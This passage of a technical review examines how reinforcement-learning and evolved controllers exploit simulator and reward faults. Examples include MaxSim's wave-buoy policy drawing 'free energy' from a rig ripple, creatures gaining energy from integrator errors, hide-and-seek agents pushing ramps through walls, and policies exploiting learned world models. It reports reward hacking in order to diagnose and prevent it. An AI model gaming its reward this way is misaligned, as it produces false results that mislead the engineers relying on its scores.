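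A policy can easily exploit this error under a position demand, because it can command the 3-metre-per-second motion directly and the simulator carries it out without any push from the take-off. If the reward is the wave force times the velocity, it gives full credit for motion that nothing opposed. Under a force demand, the missing R would still distort what the policy learns, but the error would also be visible in the motion, because a buoy released in still water would never stop bobbing. With R in place, the take-off would have to push with a peak force of 500 newtons to sustain 3 metres per second, and the logged power would be −750 watts.

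Getting R wrong is less harmful in one direction than in the other. Suppose an engineer picks the speed that looks best in a model with the wrong damping, and then uses it on the real buoy, whose R is 500:

| Damping in the model (Ns/m) | Speed chosen | Predicted power | Real power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2 m/s | 500 W | 0 W |
| 500 | 1 m/s | 250 W | 250 W |
| 1,000 | 0.5 m/s | 125 W | 187.5 W |

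Halving the damping loses all the power. Doubling it loses only a quarter, and the buoy then does better than the model predicted.

The power a buoy can absorb also has a theoretical limit that doesn't depend on the controller. According to Previsic and colleagues, a heaving buoy can absorb at most the power in a strip of wave front as wide as the wavelength divided by 2π. For waves 100 metres long, that strip is about 16 metres wide, whatever the size of the buoy. If a simulated buoy absorbs more than this, the simulation has created energy, but it may also have done so when the buoy absorbs less.

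### Losses between the buoy and the cable

Suppose that, averaged over a wave cycle, the buoy delivers 5 kilowatts to the take-off and the take-off returns 4 kilowatts to the buoy. That looks like a gain of 1 kilowatt. But if the machine is 80% efficient in each direction, the 5 kilowatts become 4 kilowatts of electricity, and returning 4 kilowatts takes 5. The device consumes a kilowatt. In general, if A is the mean power absorbed, B the mean power returned and η the efficiency each way,

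$$P_{\text{elec}} = \eta A - \frac{B}{\eta}$$

which is positive only when η² is greater than B/A. Here the machine would need to be more than 89% efficient in each direction just to break even. Absorbing 2 kilowatts and returning 1 gives the same apparent gain, yet at 80% efficiency it really produces 350 watts. A reward that counts only net mechanical power can't tell these two strategies apart, and a policy has no reason to prefer the one that works.

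Previsic and colleagues argue that the goal should be generated power rather than absorbed power. A single efficiency figure is enough for an early concept, but real losses vary with force and speed. For one hydraulic device, they built a detailed model of the power train, then reduced it to a formula that estimates the loss from torque and speed. The formula still depends on 24 physical parameters, including pipe diameters and switching frequencies.

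### A learned controller that drew power from still water

The best evidence that a policy will exploit such gaps comes from MaxSim's *Cost of Energy Optimised by Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a report on a project funded by Wave Energy Scotland, a public programme. According to Wave Energy Scotland's web page *Cost of Energy Optimised by Reinforcement Learning (CEORL)*, the project's third stage aimed to double the energy or halve the loads of a baseline controller, with a test in a wave tank. The pandemic made access to tanks uncertain, so the team used simulations and a laboratory rig instead of running the tank test.

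The baseline controller made the take-off act as a fixed spring and damper, with a force of −kz − bż, where z is the buoy's height above its resting point and ż is its velocity. An engineer finds the best k and b for each type of sea by trial. At first the learned policy also chose k and b, but it could vary them from moment to moment. The team then let it command the take-off's force directly, which cut the number of training steps by a factor of about 16. Direct control also exposed what MaxSim calls the "free-energy problem", in which the policy learned to extract energy from still water.

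The problem did not appear in the earlier design because the policy had nothing to explore. With the buoy at rest on still water, z and ż are both zero, so a spring and damper exert no force at any setting. The team had suspected a problem like this and tested for it by starting the buoy above its resting point, but the motion died away before the policy could learn anything, so they found no fault. Once the policy commanded force, its random trials kept the buoy moving long enough to reveal the flaw.

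MaxSim attributes the free energy to unrealistic aspects of the numerical simulation, which it doesn't name, and reports that several changes to the code removed it. The learned force still changed abruptly until the team added a penalty for sudden changes. After these repairs, the policy averaged 102.6 kilowatts in an idealised simulation of a full-size buoy, 83% more than the baseline's 56.1 with the same maximum force. This is below a theoretical ceiling of 145.2 kilowatts for regular waves carrying the same energy. In separate simulation software, the gain was 18% for an idealised buoy and 8% with drag, mooring forces, delays and sensor noise. The added realism may explain the drop from 18% to 8%, but not the drop from 83% to 18%, since both of those models were idealised. MaxSim acknowledges that the two programs had diverged.

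The fixes did not work on the rig, where two motors pulled on opposite ends of a tether. The policy set the force on one motor, the power take-off. The other motor imitated the buoy and the sea. A computer calculated where the buoy should be, and a fast feedback controller drove the second motor to that position. The motor kept overshooting slightly, which left a persistent ripple of about half a millimetre, 2.5 times a second. The ripple was negligible in ordinary tests, but the policy learned to enlarge it to about 1.5 millimetres and to time its pulls so that energy flowed along the tether into the take-off.

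| Controller on the rig | Simulated sea | Mean power |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed spring and damper | Waves | 2.15 W |
| Learned policy | Waves | 4.71 W |
| Learned policy | Still water | 3.69 W |

Without the still-water run, the learned policy would have appeared to more than double the power. The exploit is also visible in the frequencies. The simulated waves had no energy above about 1.55 hertz, yet in both runs the learned policies absorbed a significant share of their power near 2.5 hertz, where only the ripple could supply it.

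MaxSim gives the take-off's force as 10 newtons and the power drawn from the ripple as about 3 watts, but a 10-newton force acting on a 1.5-millimetre ripple at 2.5 hertz can transfer at most about 0.15 watts. Either one of the published figures is wrong or the power reading was too high, in which case the excess was also false reward.

If the reading was right, the energy on the rig was real, because the buoy-side motor drew it from the electricity supply, but it would not be available at sea, where no motor holds the buoy to a calculated position. This makes the rig an unusually clear observed case of an energy-creating exploit, and one in which the "simulator" was partly hardware. The position demand that caused the problem came from the machine standing in for the ocean, not from the policy, so restricting the policy to force commands did not prevent it.

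MaxSim concludes that a policy could not cheat in this way if it trained on the real target machine. That is plausible for a buoy at sea, but the report itself points out how many test sites are only stand-ins. In a narrow wave tank, for instance, a policy might learn to use waves reflected from the walls, which the open sea would not provide. (This is a conjecture. Nobody in the project observed it.)

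### What remained after the fix

In a follow-on project that ended in 2023, MaxSim switched the buoy-side motor to force demand. The computer now calculated the force of the water, the motor applied it, and the motion followed. With no feedback controller correcting the position, there was no ripple to exploit, and the company reports that the free-energy problem was gone. The change relied on a simple water model in which the buoy's effective mass is constant. MaxSim had originally chosen position demand because it expected to need a more accurate model, in which that mass varies with frequency.

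In a simulation without friction, the learned policy averaged 5.59 watts, 23% more than the 4.55 watts from the best spring and damper. On the rig, the best spring and damper produced 1.52 watts, and the learned policy produced about half that. MaxSim calls this its biggest unsolved problem.

Friction is probably part of the answer. Even the hand-tuned controller produced only a third of the power that the frictionless model predicted, and varying the friction in simulation changed both the power and the best settings. Friction also makes exploration harder, because every random push wastes energy and lowers the score the policy learns from. The policies trained on the rig used almost no reactive power, having learned to act as a damper rather than a spring, while the better baseline regularly put energy into the buoy and recovered it. The team had also rewritten its communication software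 between the two projects, so the fall from a large apparent gain to a loss does not measure how much of the earlier gain was false.

### Simulation against the wave tank

*The wave energy converter control competition (WECCCOMP)* (Ringwood, Tom and colleagues, 2023) reports the tank comparison that MaxSim could not provide. Teams designed controllers for the same device, first in simulation and then, if shortlisted, on a one-twentieth-scale model at Aalborg University in Denmark. The model was a float about 26 centimetres across on a hinged arm, with an electric motor that could both generate power and push. Each team had two and a half days at the tank. The score was the average electrical power divided by a factor that rose with peak force and peak travel, averaged over six types of sea.

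| Entry | Simulated score | Tank score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFPEN | 0.0975 | 0.1174 | +20% |
| Bradley Ling | 0.0963 | 0.0943 | −2% |
| University of Hull | 0.0826 | 0.0517 | −37% |

The ranking stayed the same. IFPEN, a French energy research institute, and Ling, an engineer, both used *model predictive control*, which repeatedly uses a model of the device and a forecast of the waves to calculate the best forces for the next few moments. The Hull team used a simpler controller that acts as a spring, a mass and a damper, and tuned its settings in the tank with a search algorithm.

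In the two mildest seas, Hull's entry consumed more energy than it produced. Its force command depended on a noisy acceleration signal, so the motor wasted energy on rapid pushes. Ringwood and colleagues also suspect a mismatch between the controller and the device. In the mildest sea, where the waves carried 0.18 watts per metre of wave front, the controller's power swung between about −0.80 and +0.78 watts, while Ling's stayed between −0.09 and +0.29. Hull's power flows were so large compared with the energy captured that a slight loss in each direction was enough to make the total negative.

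IFPEN had already studied what would happen if its model had the wrong damping. Overestimating it made little difference, but underestimating it reduced the power, as in the buoy example above. In the tank, the damping was lower than the model assumed, so the team had made the less harmful error. That may partly explain why the tank score beat the simulated one.

The competition shows that a simulator can predict harvested energy fairly well if it includes radiation, drag and conversion losses and someone has checked it against the device. It provides less evidence about learned policies, because none of the three controllers came from reinforcement learning, and the two that transferred well both planned within explicit force limits using a model close to the real device. Nobody ran a policy through millions of trials in the competition's simulator to see what it would find.

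Restricting the controller's actions can also keep out false energy. In *Coupling Smoothed Particle Hydrodynamics with Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Control*, Zhan, Martínez-Estévez and colleagues (2026) trained policies that set only the damping of each buoy's power take-off. As long as the damping is never negative, the take-off can absorb energy but cannot supply it. In two sets of tests using detailed water simulations, the policies captured 23.8% and 21.5% more energy than constant damping. This restriction rules out reactive power, and the result still depends on the water model because the tests did not include a physical device.

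### Incomplete bills for the actuator

Researchers who try to reduce drag face the same accounting problem. A blunt body in a stream sheds vortices, which increase its drag. Small jets, flaps or spinning cylinders can weaken them, but they use power. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Active Flow Control for Bluff Body Drag Reduction Using Reinforcement Learning*, set the reward in a simulation with two jets to the net saving:

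$$r = \big(\bar F_{D0} - F_D\big)\,U - P_{\text{act}}$$

Here F̄_D0 is the average drag without control, F_D the drag with it, U the speed of the stream and P_act the power of the jets. P_act is calculated from the absolute value of the cube of the jet speed, so that sucking fluid in counts as much as blowing it out. Both terms are in watts, so they can be combined without a hand-picked weight.

On hardware, an engineer can instead measure the energy the controller uses. In *Real-time reinforcement learning for turbulent state-dependent control in a bluff-body wake* (2025), the reward subtracts the electrical power used to move the flaps, calculated from current and voltage readings in the actuator circuit. That figure includes the motor's losses, which a formula based on the flow would leave out.

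Other rewards subtract only part of the energy the controller uses. The experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Active Flow Control in Experiments* (2020) used two spinning cylinders and subtracted the power lost to friction between them and the water, which rises with the cube of the spin rate. This lowered the best constant spin from full speed to about 80% of the maximum. The learned policy scored higher than any constant spin, which the researchers attribute to its varying the spin over time. But the formula omits the energy needed to speed up a cylinder. Some of the extra score could therefore come from that omission, though no published measurement shows whether it does.

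The reward can also contain the right term with the wrong weight. In *Single-step deep reinforcement learning for open-loop control of laminar and turbulent flows* (2020), the power needed to rotate the cylinders is multiplied by 0.025, so using 40 watts to reduce drag power by 1 watt leaves the reward unchanged. The researchers chose the weight so that rotation power would affect the reward without swamping the drag term. They report that the two terms ended up similar in size, which suggests that the unweighted rotation power was well above the drag power. The reward may still be useful for studying how to control the wake, but a high score is not evidence of an energy saving.

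Rotation is especially easy to undercharge. Paris, Beneddine and Dandois (2020), in *Robust flow control and optimal sensor placement using deep reinforcement learning*, compare their simulated jets with a rotating cylinder from a 2002 study by Protas and Styczek. The rotating cylinder saved 51 units of drag power for each unit spent on control, and the jets only 20. However, the 2002 calculation gave the cylinder no mass. Suppose a real one has a moment of inertia of 0.001 kilogram metres squared and swings between 50 radians per second in one direction and 50 in the other, five times a second. Its peak kinetic energy is 1.25 joules, and the motor has to supply that ten times a second. Unless it can recover the energy when it brakes, this takes 12.5 watts, and a massless model charges nothing for it. (Protas and Styczek did not use a learned controller, so theirs is an accounting gap and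 not an exploit.)

A learned controller can use little energy even when its reward has no energy term. Paris and colleagues penalised drag and sideways force but not jet power, and their policy still used less than 0.3% of the original drag power. Strong jets create sideways force, so the penalty on that force indirectly penalised strong jets. This effect depends on the physics of this particular flow, so an engineer couldn't count on it elsewhere.

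For legged robots the usual bill is mechanical power, torque times joint speed. It leaves out a great deal. A robot standing on bent knees does no mechanical work, yet its motors draw current the whole time. A common correction adds the heat produced in the motor windings, which gives, for each motor,

$$P = \max\big(0,\; \tau\omega + c\,\tau^2\big)$$

with τ for the torque, ω for the joint's speed and c for a constant that sets how much heat a given torque produces. The floor at zero means that a braking motor earns no credit. Nai, You and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion*, argue that even this is a poor guide to what the battery supplies, because the behaviour of the motors and their control electronics is complicated. They recorded the battery current of a real four-legged robot, trained a neural network to predict it from torques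 and joint speeds, and used the prediction as a penalty in simulation. Because a policy could exploit errors in the network, they kept each new policy close to the one that had gathered the data, then collected more data and repeated the process. The robot's net battery consumption fell by 24% to 28% at various speeds. The researchers measured the saving on the robot itself, alternating the old and new policies every 80 seconds, so an error in the network could not inflate it.

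In very small devices, the controller's own consumption can determine whether the system gains or loses energy. For example, a harvester might turn the vibration of a bridge into 200 microwatts. Retuning it to the current vibration raises the output to 250 microwatts but uses 3 millijoules, which the extra output takes a minute to recover. A policy trained with a reward that ignores the energy used for retuning might retune every 10 seconds. It would then use an average of 300 microwatts to produce 250, and the battery would slowly drain while the reward stayed at its maximum.

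### Real work from thermal motion

A controller can sometimes extract real energy from a still fluid. Reinalter, Panizon and colleagues (2026), in *Work Extraction via Backward Motion in Optimal Closed-Loop Stochastic Control*, trained a policy to drag a microscopic glass bead through liquid with a focused laser beam, which pulls the bead towards the beam's centre like a spring. Every few milliseconds the policy received the elapsed time and the positions of the bead and the beam, then chose where the beam should go next. It had to reach a fixed end point at a fixed time while doing as little work on the bead as possible. All the training took place on the real apparatus.

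The policy commands a position, and its command moves one end of a spring, much as a PD controller's target does. The difference is that the reward charges for every move. With the bead at x, the centre of the beam at λ and a spring stiffness κ, the work is

$$W = -\kappa \int (x - \lambda)\, d\lambda$$

Moving the beam away from the bead requires work to stretch the spring, and moving it back towards the bead recovers work as the spring relaxes. Collisions with the liquid's molecules constantly jostle the bead, typically by about 45 nanometres at this stiffness. If they push it 50 nanometres behind the beam and the policy moves the beam back onto it, the beam recovers 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules that the heat of the liquid supplied.

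When the policy had only a fraction of a second, the beam dragged the bead and did net work on it. With about 2 seconds or more, the average work became negative, so the bead did more work on the beam than the beam did on it. Most of the gain came from backward steps like the one just described. The result is credible because the measured averages, each taken over 100 runs, match an exact calculation of the best possible policy. The same theory shows that a beam moving on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the bead does, can never bring the average work below zero.

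The gain doesn't break the second law of thermodynamics, because it depends on measuring the bead, and measurement and computing also use energy. Reinalter and colleagues count only the work done on the bead, which is the right boundary for their question. But the laser, camera and computer use vastly more energy than the bead gives back, so the surplus couldn't power a device.

They also shook the liquid ten times a second in one region along the bead's path. The policy learned to steer the bead there and extract work from the shaking before moving on. MaxSim's policy similarly drew energy from the ripple on its rig. In both cases a motor supplied the energy. The shaking was part of the environment the bead's policy was meant to master, whereas the ripple does not exist at sea.

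### What an energy reward has to include

The following terms apply to any controller rewarded for harvesting or saving energy. Some belong in the reward formula and others in the simulated physics.

- Power with its sign, at the point where it becomes useful. For a generator that is the electrical output, and energy returned to the machine counts against it.
- Conversion losses in both directions, ideally as a function of force and speed. One fixed efficiency is acceptable for early work if it is on the low side.
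- Every reaction and loss that grows with motion, including radiated waves, drag and friction. Where the value is uncertain, a high estimate is usually safer than a low one.
- The work of accelerating the actuator's own moving parts, with no credit for braking unless the hardware can store the energy.
- The current a motor draws to hold a force without moving.
- The consumption of sensors, computers, valves and pumps, plus a cost for each action if actions use energy.
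- The change in stored energy between the start and end of a run. Otherwise a policy can drain a flywheel, a pressure tank or a buoy that starts high above the water, and collect a reward for energy it never harvested.
- The work done by anything that the simulator or test rig forces to follow a set path, recorded separately. If the real environment has no such source, the reward should not pay for its energy.

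All the energy terms in the reward should be in the same units and carry the same weight. An engineer may have good reasons to train with other weights, but should then report the unweighted net energy next to the score.

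## Integrators and contact solvers that add energy

A reward function that measures energy correctly can still reward false energy created by the simulator's arithmetic. This energy comes mainly from the contact solver and the *integrator*, which moves the simulation forward in small time steps. Both are approximations and can add energy that no force in the model supplied. The added energy appears as a positive R.

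### How an integrator gains or loses energy

The simplest test is a mass on a frictionless spring, whose total energy should never change. If it oscillates at ω radians per second, its acceleration at position x is −ω²x. The most basic integrator, *explicit Euler*, calculates the new position and velocity entirely from the old ones. With a step of length h,

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h\,v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\,\omega^2 x_n$$

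The energy per kilogram is ½(v² + ω²x²). When the new values go into that formula, the terms containing xv cancel, which leaves

$$E_{n+1} = (1 + \omega^2 h^2)\,E_n$$

Every step adds energy, wherever the mass is in its swing. With ω = 10 radians per second and h = 0.01 seconds, the gain is 1% per step. After one second the mass has 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 times its original energy, and after ten seconds about 21,000 times.

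A step ten times shorter cuts the gain to about 10% per second. The gain per step also rises with the square of ω, so fast motions gain energy much faster than slow ones. At ω = 50 and the original step, each step adds 25%, and the energy grows by a factor of five billion in a second.

For a spring of stiffness k simulated with time step h, the integration error acts roughly like a damper with coefficient −kh. If the model's own damping coefficient is greater than kh, the system still loses energy, but too slowly, so the error may go unnoticed.

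*Semi-implicit Euler* updates the velocity first, then uses the new velocity to update the position. This keeps the quantity v² + ω²x² − hω²xv exactly constant. The true energy differs from this quantity by at most a fraction of about hω/2 (5% here), so it fluctuates during each swing but does not drift. The energy stays bounded only while hω is below 2; above that, the motion blows up.

*Implicit Euler* calculates the changes from the new position and velocity, which it finds by solving equations. It divides the energy by 1 + ω²h² at every step. The method is very stable, but a policy trained with it may push harder than the real machine needs, or rely on swinging loads to settle by themselves.

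The classic fourth-order *Runge–Kutta* method evaluates the forces four times per step and combines the results. For the mass with ω = 10, the four methods compare as follows:

| Method | Energy after 1 s, 10 ms steps | Energy after 1 s, 1 ms steps | Work per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 2.70 × | 1.105 × | One force calculation |
| Semi-implicit Euler | Within about 5% | Within about 0.5% | One force calculation |
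| Implicit Euler | 0.37 × | 0.905 × | Solving equations |
| Runge–Kutta | 0.999999 × | 1.000000 × | Four force calculations |

### Contact as a spring

Contact is harder to simulate because touching bodies behave like a very stiff spring. *Penalty contact* models contact as a spring of stiffness k. It lets two bodies overlap by a small depth d and pushes them apart with a force kd, so the overlap stores energy kd²/2.

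When a falling object presses into the floor, it slows down, and the contact stores the kinetic energy it loses, so total energy is conserved. The simulation gains energy when an overlap appears without a matching loss of kinetic energy. An object may cross the surface in the middle of a step, before the solver checks for contact. A gripper with a prescribed position may move straight into an object, or the scene may start with two objects overlapping. With a contact stiffness of k = 100,000 newtons per metre, a 2-centimetre overlap of this kind adds 20 joules, enough to throw a 0.1-kilogram object at 20 metres per second.

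That figure assumes that the integrator computes the spring's motion accurately. The spring would then push the object out in about 1.6 milliseconds. But a simulator with a 10-millisecond step applies the initial force of 2,000 newtons for the whole step, so the object leaves at 200 metres per second with 2,000 joules of kinetic energy.

Smaller errors remain when the step is short enough to be stable. Suppose the same object bounces off the same surface with no damping, simulated by semi-implicit Euler with a step of half a millisecond. Depending on where in the step it first crosses the surface, it leaves with up to about 4% more or 4% less energy than it brought. Over many random bounces the errors roughly cancel. A policy that could time its contacts would keep the gains, and 50 perfectly timed bounces would multiply the energy by nine. (This is a worked example, not an observed exploit.)

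### Contact as a rule

*Hard contact* has no spring. The solver treats "these bodies may not overlap" as a rule and calculates whatever impulse stops them approaching each other. Overlaps still occur, for the same reasons as before, and the solver has to remove them. If it does so within one step by giving the bodies a separating velocity, that velocity is d/h. For a free 2-centimetre overlap and a 0.1-kilogram object, the two methods respond to the step size in opposite ways:

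| Step | Exit speed, penalty contact | Exit speed, hard contact corrected in one step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 200 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 1 ms | 20 m/s | 20 m/s |
| 0.1 ms | 20 m/s | 200 m/s |

So under hard contact, a shorter time step can push overlapping objects apart faster. This happens when the overlap has a fixed depth, such as one in the starting scene. If the object's own motion causes the overlap, a shorter step does no harm because it makes the overlap proportionally shallower. The exit speed also doesn't depend on mass, so heavier objects gain more energy. A 10-kilogram crate leaving at 20 metres per second would gain 2,000 joules.

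Some engines soften the correction by removing only part of the overlap at each step or by capping the separation speed. Others shift the bodies apart without changing their velocities, which adds much less energy, though lifting the 0.1-kilogram object out of the floor by 2 centimetres still adds 0.02 joules.

Another common measure is to run several short physics steps, or *substeps*, for each command from the policy. *Evolution Gym* (Bhatia, Jackson and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for designing soft robots, describes a simulator that uses penalty contact and runs 30 substeps per command, or 1,500 per second. It uses a Runge–Kutta integrator but calculates contact forces only once per substep because they take a lot of computation. The simulation of contact therefore loses most of the accuracy that Runge–Kutta provides elsewhere.

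Bhatia and colleagues added several other protections. If a spring in the robot's body stretches or shrinks by more than 25%, the simulator moves its ends to reduce the strain. This correction introduces an energy error because it changes the spring's energy without any force doing work. If the robot still folds into itself, it loses 3 points and the run restarts. The actuators also approach their commanded length gradually, which favours long, smooth movements over abrupt ones.

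### Exploits found by evolution

The classic observed cases come from evolutionary search, which copies the highest-scoring designs with random changes over many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects accounts from the researchers involved. The best-known account is of virtual creatures that Karl Sims evolved in 1994. They were made of connected blocks, and small neural networks controlled the torques at their joints.

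Sims scored his swimmers by their speed through simulated water. His first simulator used a simple Euler method, which worked for ordinary movements but accumulated errors in fast ones. Some creatures learned to twitch small body parts rapidly, which produced "free energy" that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. If this was explicit Euler, the growth formula explains why they twitched rapidly, since the gain per step rises with the square of the frequency. Sims's finished system used a Runge–Kutta method that estimated its error and shortened the step when necessary.

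Sims's jumping creatures, which were scored by height, exploited a different fault. When two corners of a creature's body touched each other in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw the creature into the air. Sims patched that too. He concluded that evolving creatures would inevitably find any energy leak, even one caused by rounding.

Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots to move across the ground. To save computing time, their simulator chose its step size from the number of cells in the robot's body, with longer steps for smaller bodies. Its accuracy therefore depended on body size, which evolution could change. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. The long steps let their lowest cells sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision, and the corrective force pushed them back up. By repeating this, the robots vibrated across the floor.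 The researchers fixed the problem by increasing damping at ground contact, raising the minimum body size, and changing the step-size rule to reduce sinking.

In the video game NERO, players placed walls so that evolving robots would learn to walk around them. The robots instead learned to wiggle up the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the game's engine, and the developers then worked around the bug. Climbing takes energy, so this was probably an energy-creating exploit, but Lehman and colleagues give no measurements.

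Numerical overflow can also create exploits. In 1997 Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that favoured low stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot. Evolution quickly produced programs with nearly perfect scores. They braked so hard that the calculated force overflowed to zero, which the simulator scored as a gentle stop. The overflow hid a force rather than adding energy, but an energy balance could still reveal it, because a 10-tonne aircraft landing at 60 metres per second has 18 megajoules of kinetic energy, which a force of zero cannot remove.

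Fixing one fault may expose another. When Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the evolutionary search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched their energy model to forbid this, but the next search exploited another gap, and they ended the collaboration.

Other high scores in the collection did not depend on a fault in the physics. Sims scored his walkers by average speed over ten seconds, and they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. A tower whose centre of mass drops by 1 metre gains enough energy to move at 4.4 metres per second. The simulation accounted for this energy correctly, but it came from the starting pose. Sims fixed this by letting each creature collapse and settle before scoring began.

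### Ramps pushed through walls

Agents trained with reinforcement learning also find faults in how simulators handle contact. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, hiders scored by staying out of sight, so they could benefit from removing the ramps that seekers used to climb into their shelters. Dharna and colleagues recount that some hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the play area at the right angle to send it through the wall and out of reach.

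The contact solver failed to stop a ramp from passing through a wall. OpenAI has not published the exact mechanism, but one common cause of such failures is that solvers push overlapping bodies apart by the shortest route. Once a ramp is more than halfway through a thin wall, the shortest way out is on the far side. A corner makes this more likely because two walls push on the ramp in different directions.

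The published accounts describe no specific fix for the ramps. The researchers put walls around the play area, and Baker and colleagues report a 10-point penalty for players who strayed too far outside an 18-metre square. Those measures addressed a different trick, in which hiders ran away indefinitely behind a wall they carried with them. Baker and colleagues list preventing such behaviour as a problem for future research.

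Removing a ramp exploits the solver but need not create energy. A better candidate is another trick from OpenAI's list, as reproduced by Packt Hub, in which seekers launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. This may not create energy either, because a real ramp also turns forward speed into height. A seeker running at 3 metres per second could legitimately rise about 46 centimetres, plus whatever height its movement force added on the way up. Without the seekers' speeds and heights, we can't tell how much of the launch energy, if any, came from the solver.

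### How physics engines compare

*Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (Erez, Tassa and Todorov, 2015) compared five physics engines, MuJoCo, PhysX, Havok, Bullet and ODE, on identical models. Its energy tests used a frictionless chain of five links and a humanoid floating without gravity or contact. MuJoCo's Runge–Kutta integrator conserved energy orders of magnitude better than any other option, but this advantage disappeared with contact.

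The engines ranked differently on momentum than on energy. MuJoCo describes a robot by its joint angles, while the other engines mostly tracked each body's position in space separately. Engines that tracked positions conserved linear momentum better, even with long time steps. Momentum drift acts like an outside push on the simulated robot, so an engine that conserves energy well can still be exploitable.

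PhysX and Havok also left out the Coriolis forces that arise in rotating bodies. Without them, a free object of uneven shape spins steadily about a fixed axis instead of tumbling. Its angular momentum changes direction with no torque acting on it, but its energy stays constant, so an energy check would miss the error, as it would miss box surfing.

The hardest test required a robot hand to hold an object while the arm swung. Erez and colleagues looked for the longest timestep at which the hand kept its grip, doubling the timestep each time. The limit was 16 ms in MuJoCo, 2 ms in PhysX, 1/4 ms in ODE and 1/32 ms in Bullet. Havok was left out because they had no working joint controller for it. The hand kept its grip in every engine tested when the timestep was short enough, so the failures came from the numerical method rather than the contact model.

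The researchers acknowledge that they developed MuJoCo, which was the slowest engine in a test with 27 loose capsules falling to the floor. Their general accuracy measure compares each engine with its own results at very short time steps, so it provides little evidence of which engine is closest to reality. The tests also did not include a policy searching for faults.

These results are out of date because the engines have changed a great deal. A later benchmark by Legged Robotics compared Bullet, ODE, MuJoCo, DART and RaiSim, but it is also old, since it predates RaiSim's release. An engineer can get more relevant evidence by measuring R for a frictionless chain and an elastic bounce, using the engine version and settings they plan to use.

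### Choosing the settings

Semi-implicit Euler is a sensible default integrator because it takes little computation and its energy error stays bounded in smooth motion. Runge–Kutta needs four force calculations per step, which is justified for long movements without contact, such as those of a satellite or a swinging crane. Implicit methods suit very stiff parts, but they require solving equations and remove some energy that the real system would keep. Explicit Euler is a poor choice for anything that oscillates.

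The step should be short enough for the stiffest contact and the lightest body that touches it. With penalty contact and semi-implicit Euler, keeping hω below 0.2 limits the energy error of an elastic bounce to about 1%. For the 0.1-kilogram object and a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, that means a step of 0.2 milliseconds instead of 10. The policy can still issue commands 100 times a second, with 50 substeps for each. Nothing that the policy or a design search controls should be able to lengthen the step.

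Lowering the stiffness instead takes less computation. At 1,000 newtons per metre, a 2-millisecond step gives the same accuracy. But the object sinks 2 centimetres into the floor when it lands at 2 metres per second, compared with 2 millimetres before, and a 10-kilogram robot standing on a single contact point sinks 10 centimetres. That may be acceptable for a soft gripper, but hardly for a walking robot.

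Contact damping removes false energy along with some real energy. This does little harm when simulating a robot that walks or grasps, but it would spoil the simulation of a hopping robot or a bouncing ball. The damping value should come from a measured bounce if possible.

With hard contact, the main protection is a cap on the speed at which the solver separates overlapping objects. At a cap of 0.5 metres per second, the 0.1-kilogram object can gain at most about 0.013 joules from rest each time the solver pushes it out of an overlap, but a 2-centimetre overlap then takes at least 40 milliseconds to clear. If the solver also runs too few iterations to stop a hard push completely, the slow correction may not keep up, and a policy that keeps pushing could force an object through a thin wall. Running more iterations reduces this risk but takes more computing time, while thickening the wall adds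 almost none.

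## Training inside a learned model of the physics

A *learned dynamics model* is a neural network trained on recorded motion to predict a system's next state. Engineers use one as a simulator when the physics is hard to write down or when they have only recordings. A hand-written simulator has an energy balance in its equations, which a poor integrator or contact solver can break, but a learned model usually has no such balance.

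### From a recording to a simulator

The recording consists of transitions, each holding a state s, the action a that followed, and the next state s′. Training adjusts the network's weights w to reduce its average error over N transitions:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\| f_w(s_i, a_i) - s'_i \big\|^2$$

To simulate, the engineer starts from a recorded state, gets an action from the policy, and feeds both into the network. The prediction becomes the next state, and the process repeats. Researchers call such a run a *rollout* and describe its motion as *imagined*.

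The loss has no energy term. Suppose a cart coasts without friction and the network predicts its speed 1% too high at every step. The error one step ahead would be small, but the cart's kinetic energy grows by about 2% per step and is 7.3 times too large after 100 steps. A prediction 1% too low fits equally well and makes the cart slow down. *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski, 2019) shows an ordinary network losing energy in this way, with a mass on a frictionless spring spiralling towards rest. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) also finds that a network can follow an object's motion closely and still violate conservation of energy.

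A network can learn something like energy and still fail to conserve it. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) used the learning algorithm DreamerV3 to train a model on videos of a frictionless pendulum. The model's internal state came to include a quantity that tracked the pendulum's energy and stayed roughly constant as long as the model received new images. The quantity drifted when the model had to predict without them, and correcting the drift improved the predictions.

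### How a policy leaves the data

The recording constrains the network only near the recorded states, and elsewhere the network extrapolates. As a policy tries new actions, it reaches unrecorded states where some of the network's predictions will be too favourable. Those predictions raise the reward, so training steers the policy back to those states. On a real machine, the next measurement would expose the error, but training inside the model includes no such measurement.

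*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave an early demonstration of a policy exploiting errors in a learned model, using a video game in which the player dodges fireballs. They trained a network to model the game from 10,000 runs of random play, then trained a policy entirely inside that network. In some runs the policy moved in a way that stopped the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, which the player cannot do in the real game.

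Their remedy was to add randomness to the network's predictions. With very little, the policy survived for 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps in the model but only 193 in the game, fewer than the 210 of random play. At that setting the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the policy did, so the high score came more from this flaw than from the policy's skill. With the best amount of randomness, the policy lasted 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game. More than that made the model too hard to learn from.

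*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. The paper proves that when policies can vary continuously, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or scores them all equally. The proof covers only systems with finitely many states and actions, and the wrongly ranked policies may differ by very little. It therefore shows that some exploitable error is nearly always present, but not that training will find a harmful one.

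### An audit of a learned walking simulator

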